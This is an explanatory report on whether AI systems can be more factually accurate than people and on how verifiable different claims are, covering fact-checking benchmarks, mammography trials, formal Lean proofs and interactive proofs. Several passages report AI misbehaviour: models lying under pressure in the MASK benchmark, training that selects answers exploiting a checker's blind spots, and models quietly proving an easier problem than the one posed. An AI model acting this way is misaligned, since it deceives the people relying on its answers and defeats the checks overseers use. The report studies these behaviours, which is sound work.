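# Factual accuracy of superhuman AI systems and the verifiability of different kinds of truth

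## What factual accuracy means and which humans it is compared with

Factual accuracy is the share of a source's claims, or of its answers to a set of questions, that are true. The term applies to people, reference books and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially large language models, which learn from large collections of text and write answers in prose. A system has superhuman accuracy if it is right more often than a stated group of people on a stated class of questions. Whether AI systems can reach that level, and how anyone would know if they had, depends largely on the kind of question. People use different methods to check a birthday, a theorem, a current tax rate, the cause of a war and the fairness of an election, and they may not be able to check some of these at all.

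Suppose someone asks an AI system in what year the US House of Representatives impeached President Andrew Johnson, and whether the affair set a precedent that Congress should impeach only for serious misconduct and not over political disagreements. Anyone can look up the year, which is 1868, but the claim about precedent is harder to verify. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) uses it as an example of a claim that a checker cannot split into small pieces without losing its meaning, and historians who agree on every vote and speech can still disagree about it.

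"More accurate than humans" is easy to define for the year. Researchers can ask the system and some people for a few hundred such dates and count the errors. The system will easily beat people who answer from memory, but people with a search engine will make so few errors that it can do little better than match them. For the precedent, nobody has a list of right answers to check against. A system that agrees with most historians is exactly as accurate as they are, but how accurate they are is unknown, and if it disagrees with them, counting agreements will not show whether it is better or worse.

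### Truth, records and scores

In this report, a claim is a single statement that can be true or false. Ground truth is the fact of the matter, as distinct from anyone's record of it. An answer key is the record that examiners use for marking, and answer keys contain mistakes.

In practice researchers almost always measure accuracy against a record. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked language models for short biographies of 183 people and split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information apiece. The score of a biography is then a simple fraction:

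score = (atomic facts that the chosen source supports) / (all atomic facts in the biography)

The chosen source was Wikipedia. Min and colleagues said explicitly that they were measuring support by a source that readers trust, not truth. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a re-examination of methods for making language models more accurate, showed more clearly how much the results depend on the source. When the same biographies were re-checked against only the subject's own Wikipedia article, measured accuracy fell by about twenty points for the methods that produce long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed.

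An accuracy score also depends on how it counts requests that a system declines. The ChatGPT of early 2023 scored 58.3% on the biographies it wrote, but it declined to write 14.2% of those requested. If those count as failures, its score drops to 50.0%. Declining to answer, or saying that one does not know, is called abstention. Whether abstention should lower a score depends on what the score is for. A patient, for example, would usually prefer "I don't know" to an invented dosage.

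An invented answer is called a hallucination, a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. Kalai and colleagues partly blame the way researchers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

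Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. If a system gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right; if only 60 are, the system is overconfident. A system can be perfectly calibrated without being accurate. For example, a program that answers true-or-false questions by tossing a coin, and labels each answer "50% sure", is perfectly calibrated but right only about half the time. For a reader who has to act on a single answer, good calibration may be more useful than a few extra points of average accuracy, because the stated confidence helps the reader decide whether to double-check that answer.

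### Accuracy without honesty, and honesty without accuracy

Accuracy is also separate from honesty. Because people often confuse the two, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test in *The MASK Benchmark* to measure them separately. They distinguish the ground truth T, the system's belief B and its statement S. The system is inaccurate if B differs from T. It lies if S differs from B and the statement is meant to make somebody accept it as true. "Belief" here means only the answer that a model gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say otherwise. Ren and colleagues therefore asked each model a factual question several times in neutral words (the US poverty rate in 2020, for instance), and separately gave it a task, such as drafting a press statement, in which a false figure would be convenient.

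Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). All of the models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date, but they still show that models can become more accurate without lying less.

An AI system can also be honest but inaccurate. *Truthful AI*, a 2021 proposal for standards of truthfulness, pointed out that AI systems "could systematically state falsehoods despite being honest".

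A model trained on textbooks that share an error would repeat that error without lying. A model can also withhold a correct answer. Ren and colleagues count only outright falsehoods as lies, so they would not count evading a question as lying.

The distinction is harder to apply to a system more capable than its users. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates dishonesty (stating what the system assesses as false) from incompetence (stating a falsehood that it assesses as true), and concedes that honesty has no working definition where researchers cannot tell what the system assesses as true. When nobody can check an answer, an observer cannot tell a mistake from a lie. Ren and colleagues deliberately left widely debated questions out of their test, so their results do not extend to anything like the precedent in Johnson's case.

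### More accurate than whom?

A system's comparator is the people it is compared with, together with the time and tools they have. The comparator could be an average person, a paid crowd worker (someone who does small online tasks for small fees), a specialist, or a panel of specialists with a library and a week to work. The most demanding comparator is the whole human record. No system can be more accurate than that record about the year of Andrew Johnson's impeachment, because the record is already right. A system could improve on the record only where documents conflict or leave something out.

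The human comparison group varies even within one company. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarizes Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme, which ranks systems against percentiles of skilled adults and reserves "superhuman" for those that outperform 100% of humans. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions and with the same tools as the system. That baseline is sensible for general ability but poor for expertise, because a system could beat 99% of such a sample on tax law and still lose to most tax lawyers. Burnell and colleagues want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from a 99th-percentile score.

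Whether a model is more accurate than humans can depend on which humans it is compared with. In *CANDY* (2025), a study of fact-checking on Chinese misinformation, a language model judged 71% of the items from after 2023 correctly. Four groups of people with different levels of education, working on their own, scored 61.7%, 66.3%, 72.3% and 72.7%, so the model was more accurate than two of the groups and less accurate than the other two. On items from before 2023, the model scored 78% and beat all four groups. When people could use both the model and the web, the best group scored 86.7% on the later items.

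Published comparisons often omit the information a reader needs to make that choice. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests for models that interpret images. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for the people who took the test. Older claims of superhuman performance have the same problem. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) re-examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests. Machines had outscored people on six of them. The human scores seem a poor measure of human performance, because on most of the tests people had answered only a small part of the questions (3% in one case), and on one test their pay averaged $3.60 an hour.

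### The SAFE study

The best-known dispute over a comparator in fact-checking began in March 2024, when Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, presented a system from Google DeepMind called SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. SAFE uses a language model to check long answers, in these steps:

1. The model splits the answer into individual facts.
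2. It rewrites each fact to stand alone, so that "the film" becomes the name of the film.
3. It discards facts that have no bearing on the question.
4. It writes a Google query and collects the results, by default five times for each fact.
5. It decides whether the results support the fact.

Wei and colleagues ran SAFE on about 16,000 facts that people had already labelled, and it agreed with them on 72%. The researchers then reviewed a random 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the human labelling. In the preprint's abstract, they described the result as "superhuman rating performance".

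If the 100 cases are typical of the disagreements, SAFE was right and the human label wrong on about 21% of all the facts (76% of the 28% on which they disagreed), and the reverse was true on at most 7%. SAFE was therefore clearly more accurate than the human labels, even allowing for a sampling error of about eight points on the 76%. These figures don't show how accurate SAFE is overall, because SAFE and the people may have made the same mistakes on the 72% of facts where they agreed.

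Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of inflated claims, objected to the word "superhuman". VentureBeat reported his suggestion that it might here mean only "better than an underpaid crowd worker", which he said was "Like saying that 1985 chess software was superhuman." The abstract of the conference version of *Long-form factuality in large language models* gives the same figures but states more exactly that language models "can outperform crowdsourced human annotators".

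Marcus was right to ask which humans SAFE was compared with, but "underpaid crowd worker" does not quite fit them. According to Song and colleagues, the SAFE evaluation used only the biographies from FActScore. To label those biographies, Min and colleagues hired freelancers who listed fact-checking as their expertise, gave them a two-hour qualification test and paid them $15 to $25 an hour. The more serious handicap was that the freelancers checked facts against English Wikipedia, whereas SAFE could search the web. Some labels were wrong even when Wikipedia contained the answer. One freelancer rejected the statement that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which appears in Wikipedia's article on the newspaper but not in the one on Arbore.

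For the later paper *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three people with full internet access labeled 786 facts from the same biography task. SAFE agreed with their majority view 84.5% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 72%, because the sample was different and a majority of three is steadier than one person. But it suggests that a good part of the original disagreement came from the sources available to the freelancers. Wei and colleagues showed that SAFE beat freelance fact-checkers who were working mostly alone, from Wikipedia, on biographies, but they did not compare it with professional fact-checkers.

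Crowd workers have since become an easier standard for language models to beat. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) pooled 14 papers in which people had coded texts, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Average agreement with the original human coders was 0.329 for language models and 0.199 for crowd workers. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a study of how AI assistants treat their users, inspected cases where a model and crowd workers disagreed, and tended to agree with the model. Both results are about agreement with people, so neither can show that the models were closer to the truth.

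### A comparison against disease

Breast cancer screening offers a different standard. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read each X-ray, which is the usual practice. In the other group, an AI system assigned each X-ray to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

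The key measure is sensitivity, the share of cancers caught at the screening out of all those found either then or before the next round. It was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The extra detections did not bring more false alarms, since the screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer in both groups.

Here the readings are marked against biopsies and later diagnoses, not another radiologist's opinion of the X-ray. A cancer that surfaces a year later counts as a miss, however reasonable the reading looked at the time. This is a much firmer basis for a claim of better-than-human accuracy than the labels in the SAFE study, but it has limits. One is that finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble raises sensitivity as much as finding a dangerous one. The published rates imply that screening caught roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while about 82 and 93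 respectively surfaced later, a difference that could be chance. The higher sensitivity therefore comes mainly from finding more cancers at screening. The gain appeared for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, and this makes it less likely that harmless cancers explain it.

Radiologists using AI did best in the Swedish trial. No group of women was screened by AI alone, so the trial does not show that the system reads X-rays better than radiologists do. Two studies of screenings in southern Denmark from 2014 to 2018 suggest how a system might do by itself. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* tested a commercial system set to match the average sensitivity of the first radiologist to read each X-ray. The system raised slightly more false alarms than those radiologists,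 which puts it about level with one radiologist. But *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* gives a sensitivity of 63.7% for the first reader and 73.9% for two readers with arbitration when they disagreed. A system that only matches the sensitivity of one radiologist would therefore be about ten percentage points below that of two, though newer systems may well have closed that gap.

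Human accuracy also depends on the conditions of the test. For *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists re-read 758 examinations, half of them with cancer. Readers had caught 61% of those cancers in routine screening. In the test, radiologists caught 81%, but the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 98% to 67%, presumably because the radiologists expected to find cancer. With AI support in the same test, they caught only 75% of the cancers. Judged by this laboratory test alone, AI would seem to make radiologists miss more cancers, the reverse of the Swedish result from ordinary screening. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes a larger trial that will include nearly 700,000 women over three years.

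Superhuman accuracy is easiest to show when the standard does not depend on human judgement. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) begins by contrasting classification with games, where a program proves its superiority by winning. Using human labels as the ground truth assumes that the humans are better. If Wei and colleagues had treated the freelancers' labels as the final answer key, SAFE would have scored 72%, and its corrections of human mistakes would have counted as errors. Forecasting contests avoid this problem because events determine the correct answers.

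Even in medicine, a standard can be more or less independent of the people it is used to judge. In the Danish data, the system caught fewer of the cancers found at screening than the first readers did (1,166 against 1,252) but more of those found later (126 against 39). This must be partly because radiologists decided which women had further tests, so the cancers found at screening were by definition ones that radiologists had noticed. In history, the year of Johnson's impeachment can be checked against a document from the time, which is nearly as good a standard as a biopsy, but the precedent can be checked only against the judgement of other historians.

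## What makes a claim verifiable

A claim is verifiable for a particular person if that person can establish whether it is true or false with given resources and by a given time. Anyone with a search engine can verify the year of Andrew Johnson's impeachment in a minute. In 1995 only specialists could verify the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2), and they needed months. A full statement of a claim's verifiability would therefore specify the checker, the resources and the time, along with the chance of error the checker will accept, since very few checks are infallible.

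A verifiable claim can be false. "The House impeached Johnson in 1870" is as verifiable as the correct date, because the same record confirms 1868 and refutes 1870. A claim can also be known to one person without being verifiable by others. Kalai knew the right birthday while DeepSeek-V3 was guessing at it, but a stranger who saw only the model's three answers could not have told which, if any, was right. Expert agreement doesn't make a claim verifiable either, since experts can agree for decades on a flawed argument. Verifiability also doesn't depend on importance. It is easy to verify the number of pages in a telephone directory and hard to verify whether an election was fair, though the election matters far more.

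### Six dimensions

Some claims have no definite answer until someone makes the wording more precise. A commenter on the online essay *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives the example of a pile of sand. Anyone can see that a twelve-inch pile is more than six inches tall. For a pile of 6.0000001 inches, a checker would need very precise instruments and would also have to decide what "tall" means for a heap of loose grains. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on testing AI systems, draws the same distinction between tasks whose goal is unclear and tasks whose goal is clear but hard to confirm anyone has reached.

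The time a check takes and the expertise it requires also vary separately. A pathologist may need only a few minutes to check a diagnosis against a tissue sample, but the patient might not be able to check it even after studying the same slide for a week. Verifiability also depends on when the evidence arrives. Anyone can check a forecast of next year's election, but only once the result is known. Some checks go out of date, so a tax rate that someone verified in March may be wrong in April.

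The last dimension is whether people agree on how to check a claim, which is different from agreeing on whether it is true. Two people who bet against each other on an election disagree about who will win but agree on how to settle the bet. Two historians may both think that Johnson's case set a precedent but disagree about what evidence would show it.

| Claim | Determinate answer? | Who can check | Cost | When evidence arrives | Stable? | Agreement on the check |
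|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The House impeached Johnson in 1868 | Yes | Anyone who can read the record | Minutes | Already here | Yes | Very high |
| A certain private person was born on 15 June | Yes | Family, or a registry official | Minutes with access, otherwise prohibitive | Already here | Yes | Very high |
| Fermat's Last Theorem is true | Yes | Specialists, or a computer with a formal proof | Months of expert work in 1995 | Already here | Yes | Very high |
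| A country's sales tax is 20% | Yes | Anyone with the official notice | Minutes | Already here | No | Very high |
| A certain party will win the next election | Yes | Anyone | Minutes | After the vote | Yes, once decided | High |
| Eating only bison and broccoli improves health | Only with a definition of "health" | A clinical research team | A large budget | After years | May vary between populations | Fairly high |
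| This program has no security flaws | Only with a definition of "flaw" | Security experts | Large, with no natural end | A flaw may appear any day | No, updates change it | Partial |
| Johnson's case set a precedent against political impeachments | Doubtful | Historians and lawyers | Weeks of reading | Mostly here | Interpretations shift | Low |
| Last year's election was fair | Depends on the standard | Observers, courts, statisticians | Large | Weeks to years | Mostly | High for the count, low for "fair" |
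| Caesar had an even number of hairs on his head at the Rubicon | Yes, on the usual view | Nobody now alive | No sum would be enough | Only in 49 BC | Yes | High: count them |

These entries are rough judgements. Some change as technology improves, and they can also depend on who is attempting the answer. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving 12 AI models from a three-year span the same task of reproducing a piece of research. The earliest models got so little right that no grader could have given them any marks, and anyone judging by those attempts might have thought the task impossible to verify.

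### Finding an answer and checking one

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Most people would need many divisions to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but only one multiplication to check that 83 and 97 work. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by AI researcher Jason Wei (not the Wei who led the SAFE study), collects similar examples, such as a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Other answers, such as the sum of two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to find. Checking can also take far longer, as with a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a few seconds but which would take years to test.

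Preparation can widen the gap between how hard a problem is to solve and how hard its answer is to check. With an answer key, a marker can grade a hard competition problem instantly, and with good test cases, a programmer can check code without reading it. Making the key or the tests still takes a lot of work, and any mistakes in them carry over into every later check.

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify for the purpose of training AI:

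1. Everyone agrees what a good solution is. (Wei calls this "objective truth".)
2. A checker needs only seconds for each solution.
3. It can check many solutions at once.
4. Its verdicts follow the real quality of the solutions closely.
5. It can rank solutions from worse to better, and not merely pass or fail them.

Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. This is because in reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the ones a checker accepted. Anyone with a fast, reliable checker has most of what they need to train a model this way. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, similarly concludes that AI may pass the best experts at mathematics and code, while work that depends on context and common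 sense lags behind.

The AI results in mathematics of 2026 fit this well. Wei's evidence from benchmarks is weaker than it looks because, as Wei points out, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so easy-to-verify tests are over-represented among those AI has solved. The first property also requires only agreement, so if everyone agrees on a wrong answer, training will teach it. The claim also depends on what counts as "solvable". Questions about people's birthdays, with an answer key, have the first four properties, but a model can't learn to work out a birthday it has never come across by practicing on other people's.

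### The objection from arbitrary inputs

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* disputes the intuition that checking an answer is generally easier than finding one. Computer scientists call a problem NP if its proposed solutions are quick to check, and most of them believe that some NP problems are very slow to solve. According to the essay, people generalize from NP problems to all problems, but they can only conclude that checking is easier than finding among problems where checking is easy.

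Its counterexample is a request for a computer program that eventually stops, which anyone can write in one line. But in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can decide whether a given program will stop, as Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* explains. The usual argument is that if such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that ran the procedure on itself and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted. Checking is so hard here because the checker must handle every possible input, including one that an adversary has designed to fool it.

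Several people in the discussion thought that this proved less than it seemed to, because a customer who wants a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop, or demand a proof along with it. A formal result by the computer scientists Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato supports this reply. They compared finding a correct statement about a program with checking one supplied by someone else. In their model, finding is never easier than checking, and it is strictly harder when there are infinitely many possible statements. However, their checker only has to be sound, which means that it never accepts a false statement but may reject true ones.

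The essay's defenders answered that an adversary will look for a program that seems obviously fine but isn't. Both sides then turned to software security, where their disagreement became clearer. Someone who claims that a program has a particular flaw can prove it by carrying out the attack. No comparable demonstration can prove that a program has no flaws, and fixing flaws one at a time never shows that none are left. It is therefore often easy for a checker to confirm that an error exists, but very hard or impossible to confirm that there are none.

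With AI systems, it matters a good deal who chooses the inputs to a checker. If developers train a model on whatever answers a checker accepts, they select for answers that pass, including some that pass because of the checker's blind spots. This has much the same effect as an adversary choosing the inputs, even if no one intends it.

There is some evidence that errors become harder to notice as models improve, even without such training. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and judge each other's solutions without seeing the correct answers. The judges rejected wrong solutions less often when a stronger model had written them. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better judges too, but on the hardest problems their advantage was sometimes small. The models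 are now old and the problems all had known answers, so the exact pattern may differ for newer models or for problems without known answers.

### Certificates

When a claim is hard to check, the most useful remedy is to ask for a certificate, which is evidence supplied with the claim that lets someone check it without trusting whoever made it. Suppose Alice multiplies two enormous prime numbers and tells Bob that the result has exactly two prime factors. Bob could spend years trying to confirm this and fail. If Alice also gives him the two factors as a certificate, he can check in moments that they are prime and that multiplying them gives her number.

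In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a striking example. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length by means of polynomials, formulas built from addition and multiplication. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, which shows whether the map is reversible in the neighbourhood of a given point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then the whole map is reversible by polynomials. As Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, relate, Alpöge credited a colleague with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to this map, which takes x, y, z to three new numbers:

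- first: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- second: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- third: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

For the input (0, 0, −1/4), nearly every term is zero and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first formula then gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second gives −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Two different inputs have the same output, so the map has no inverse. The remaining step is to check that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes longer by hand but is routine.

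In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao calls the verification extremely quick and thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the map. The map's Jacobian determinant could have had 1,329 terms besides the constant, all of which must cancel. Ramos and colleagues dated their computer-checked confirmation the day after the announcement. They also extended the result to every higher dimension but made no claim about two dimensions, where the conjecture is still open.

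A single counterexample can refute a claim about all maps, but a certificate that a general claim is true has to be a proof, and proofs can be very long. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, and Wiles needed about a year to work around it. The published version is 129 pages long.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, from August 2026. Dozens of AI agents wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean's kernel, a fairly small program, checks that each step follows from earlier ones, so no human has to read them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* adds that people wrote only one line of mathematics or code for the run, the statement of the theorem.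 Other agents usually checked the intermediate statements before work on them began, which saved effort by catching several false ones early. A reader does not need to rely on those checks, or on the lemmas having accurate names, if the theorem's statement means the right thing and the kernel accepts the proof.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even larger case. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its proof, by about 100 mathematicians, takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In 24 days Axiom, a company that applies AI to mathematics, produced a Lean version of the proof with 43.1 million lines. Most of the errors this exposed in the literature were minor, but in 34 places the company had to resolve a noteworthy deviation from the published record. The most substantial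 concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, found a problem in a published argument that experts had accepted for the theorem, and proved it another way.

### What a formal proof leaves to trust

A computer-checked proof establishes the intended claim only if the formal statement means what people think it means. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models sometimes rewrite a problem into an easier one and prove that instead. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can show that a statement has been proved, but not that it is the intended statement. It recommends that a trusted person write the statement first, in a separate file. A program called comparator then checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement and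 uses no unapproved axioms. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones.

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is close to ideal for a specialist to check, because it involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. Anthropic used comparator to confirm that the formal statement matched the version in Lean's main community library. For the classification of finite simple groups, the formal statement has to define sixteen infinite families of one type and 26 exceptional groups, one of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. A specialist would have much more to read than for Fermat, though far less than the 15,000 pages of the proof.

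The checking software also has to be sound. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of Lean that appeared to prove the theorem, with the blue marks that signal success. The security company had found a function for extracting part of a text whose logical definition and compiled program gave different results. For one input, the definition gave an empty text, but the program returned the whole text. The "proof" combined these results to conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and then derived Fermat's theorem, since any statement follows from a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault. The trick depended on an extra axiom, which says that the compiler can be trusted, and Lean lists this axiom when a user checks what a proof assumes. The Anthropic proof uses only the three standard axioms, so the bug does not affect it.

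Bugs in the kernel are more serious, and people found two in July 2026. The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), describe one that a researcher discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It didn't affect checks with comparator, but the other bug did. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar used AI assistance to produce a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and published it on 25 July. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to its essentials and reported it, and the Lean team had a fix within an hour.

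An independent checker called nanoda did not have the same bug, but The Lean Language Reference notes that Kumar showed one proof could exploit the Lean bug and a separate bug in nanoda at the same time. If two programs each miss one honest mistake in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, both will miss about one in a million. But someone trying to fool them can design a proof to exploit weaknesses in both, so multiplying their error rates no longer gives the chance that both will miss the error.

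### Testing a stronger party without a certificate

A weak checker may be able to test a claim by asking questions, even when the claim has no obvious certificate. The standard example, published by Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson in the 1980s, is the claim that two graphs are not isomorphic. A graph is a set of dots with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if they are the same graph with the dots relabelled. Someone can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the relabelling, but to prove that they are not, they would have to rule out every relabelling, and there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ of these for 50 dots.

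Suppose that a very powerful computer, the prover, asserts that graphs A and B are not isomorphic. A person with a coin and modest computing power can test this as follows:

1. The checker tosses a coin in secret to choose A or B.
2. The checker shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to say which graph it came from.
4. They repeat this with a fresh coin toss and a fresh shuffle each time.

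Let A be a hexagon and B two separate triangles. Both have six dots and six lines, with two lines meeting at each dot. Shuffling the labels never changes the number of separate pieces, which is one for A and two for B, so an honest prover always answers correctly. In large graphs, the difference may be far too subtle for the checker to find, but a powerful enough prover still can.

If the prover is lying, and A and B are really the same graph under different labels, then a shuffled A looks exactly like a shuffled B. The shuffled graph contains no information about the coin toss, so the prover can only guess, however intelligent it is. It passes one round with probability 1/2, and all 20 rounds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

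This is the chance that a liar passes, which differs from the chance that a prover who passes is lying. If a million liars and one honest prover take the test, about half of those who pass will be lying. A suspicious checker can ask for more rounds, since each one halves a liar's chance of passing. The coin flips must stay secret, because a prover that can see them will pass every time.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that a checker with limited computing power can use conversations of this general kind to verify any claim that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory. This holds even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe. In many board games, for example, the checker could verify a claim that the first player can force a win on a very large board. These results later inspired proposals for debates between AI models.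 All of these methods need an exactly stated claim, and nobody knows how to put "Johnson's case set a precedent" into that form.

### Truths that nobody could verify

When Caesar crossed the Rubicon in January of 49 BC, the number of hairs on his head was presumably either even or odd, given an agreed boundary between head and neck. Suetonius, a Roman biographer, wrote that Caesar was going bald. We can also be quite sure he had fewer than a million hairs, because nobody has that many. But no evidence now bears on whether the number was even. An AI system that answered "even" would have a 50% chance of being right, and a far more intelligent system would have the same chance.

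In "Truth" (1959), the philosopher Michael Dummett considers the statement "Jones was brave", about a man who died without ever facing danger. If nothing Jones did, and nothing else anyone could discover, would count for or against his bravery, it is not clear what could make the statement true. Dummett doubted that there need be any truth of the matter in such cases.

Dummett later turned this into a general argument about meaning. People learn language from what others say and do in circumstances that both can observe, so a speaker's understanding of a sentence must be visible in what the speaker can do. Speakers show that they understand "there are six eggs in the box" by opening the box and counting. When no one could recognize that a sentence is true, speakers can still show that they know what would be evidence for it, but nothing they do could show that they grasp some further condition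 that makes it true regardless of all evidence. Dummett inferred that understanding a statement consists in knowing what would justify it. In that case, no statement can be true unless it could be justified, and we are not entitled to assume that every statement is either true or false.

Realists, who think that truth does not depend on anyone's ability to recognize it, reply that we understand the sentence about Caesar through its parts. People learn "hair", "head" and "even" from cases they can check, then combine the words in the usual way. They can show that they understand the result by inferring, for instance, that if Caesar had exactly 90,000 hairs, the number was even. This reply answers Dummett if the ability to combine words in this way counts as grasping a condition that no one could recognize, but Dummett thought it assumed what realists had to prove.

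I find another realist point more persuasive for this example. A patient slave could have counted Caesar's hairs that morning and written the number down. It would be odd if the existence of a fact about the number depended on whether anyone had counted, or on whether the note later burned. Dummett came to accept something close to this in *Truth and the Past* (2004), which allows that a statement about the past can be true because someone suitably placed at the time could have established it. This helps more with Caesar's hair than with Jones's courage, for which there may never have been anything to observe.

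In 1963, Frederic Fitch published a short logical argument that if any truths remain unknown, some truths are unknowable. Suppose that the number was even and that nobody ever knows it. Then "the number was even, and nobody ever knows that it was" is true. But nobody could know this truth, because knowing the first half would make the second half false. If the number was odd, the same argument works with "odd". A follower of Dummett can resist by refusing to assume that the number was one or the other, but this means giving up a piece of ordinary logic for a question that someone could have settled by counting.

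## How a system taught by humans can become more accurate than they are

People can check a great many claims, but it doesn't follow that a system they have trained could be right about those claims more often than they are. There is a simple argument that it could not:

1. A language model learns from text that people wrote and from people's judgements of its answers.
2. The text and the judgements both contain errors.
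3. A learner cannot be more accurate than whatever it learns from.
4. Therefore a language model cannot be more accurate than people.

Human text contains errors, including some that nearly everyone makes. In *Prevalence of neuromyths among psychology students*, 91% of psychology students and 97% of trainee teachers accepted the myth that students learn better from material that suits their "learning type". People's judgements of a model's answers are no more reliable, since people can give a high mark to a false answer they like. But a modern system can also learn from calculations, games and automatic tests. And learners can become more accurate than their sources. For example, a pupil whose two arithmetic books contain different misprints can work through the sums and end up with fewer errors than either book.

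"More accurate than people" could mean more accurate than the typical author of the training text, than the best author on each subject, or than all the authors could be if they pooled what they know. The first standard is easy to meet, since hardly anyone knows both tax law and organic chemistry. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, lists "regression to the mean" and "training-data regurgitation" among the common misconceptions about these systems. The other two standards are harder, and whether a system can meet them depends on what kind of errors the authors make.

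### Averaging out independent errors

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states it for an odd number of equally reliable voters who choose between two answers, are right more often than not, and make their mistakes independently. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right increases and approaches 100%.

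Suppose that each voter is right 60% of the time. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which makes 64.8%. For n voters who are each right with probability p, the general formula is:

P(majority right) = the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

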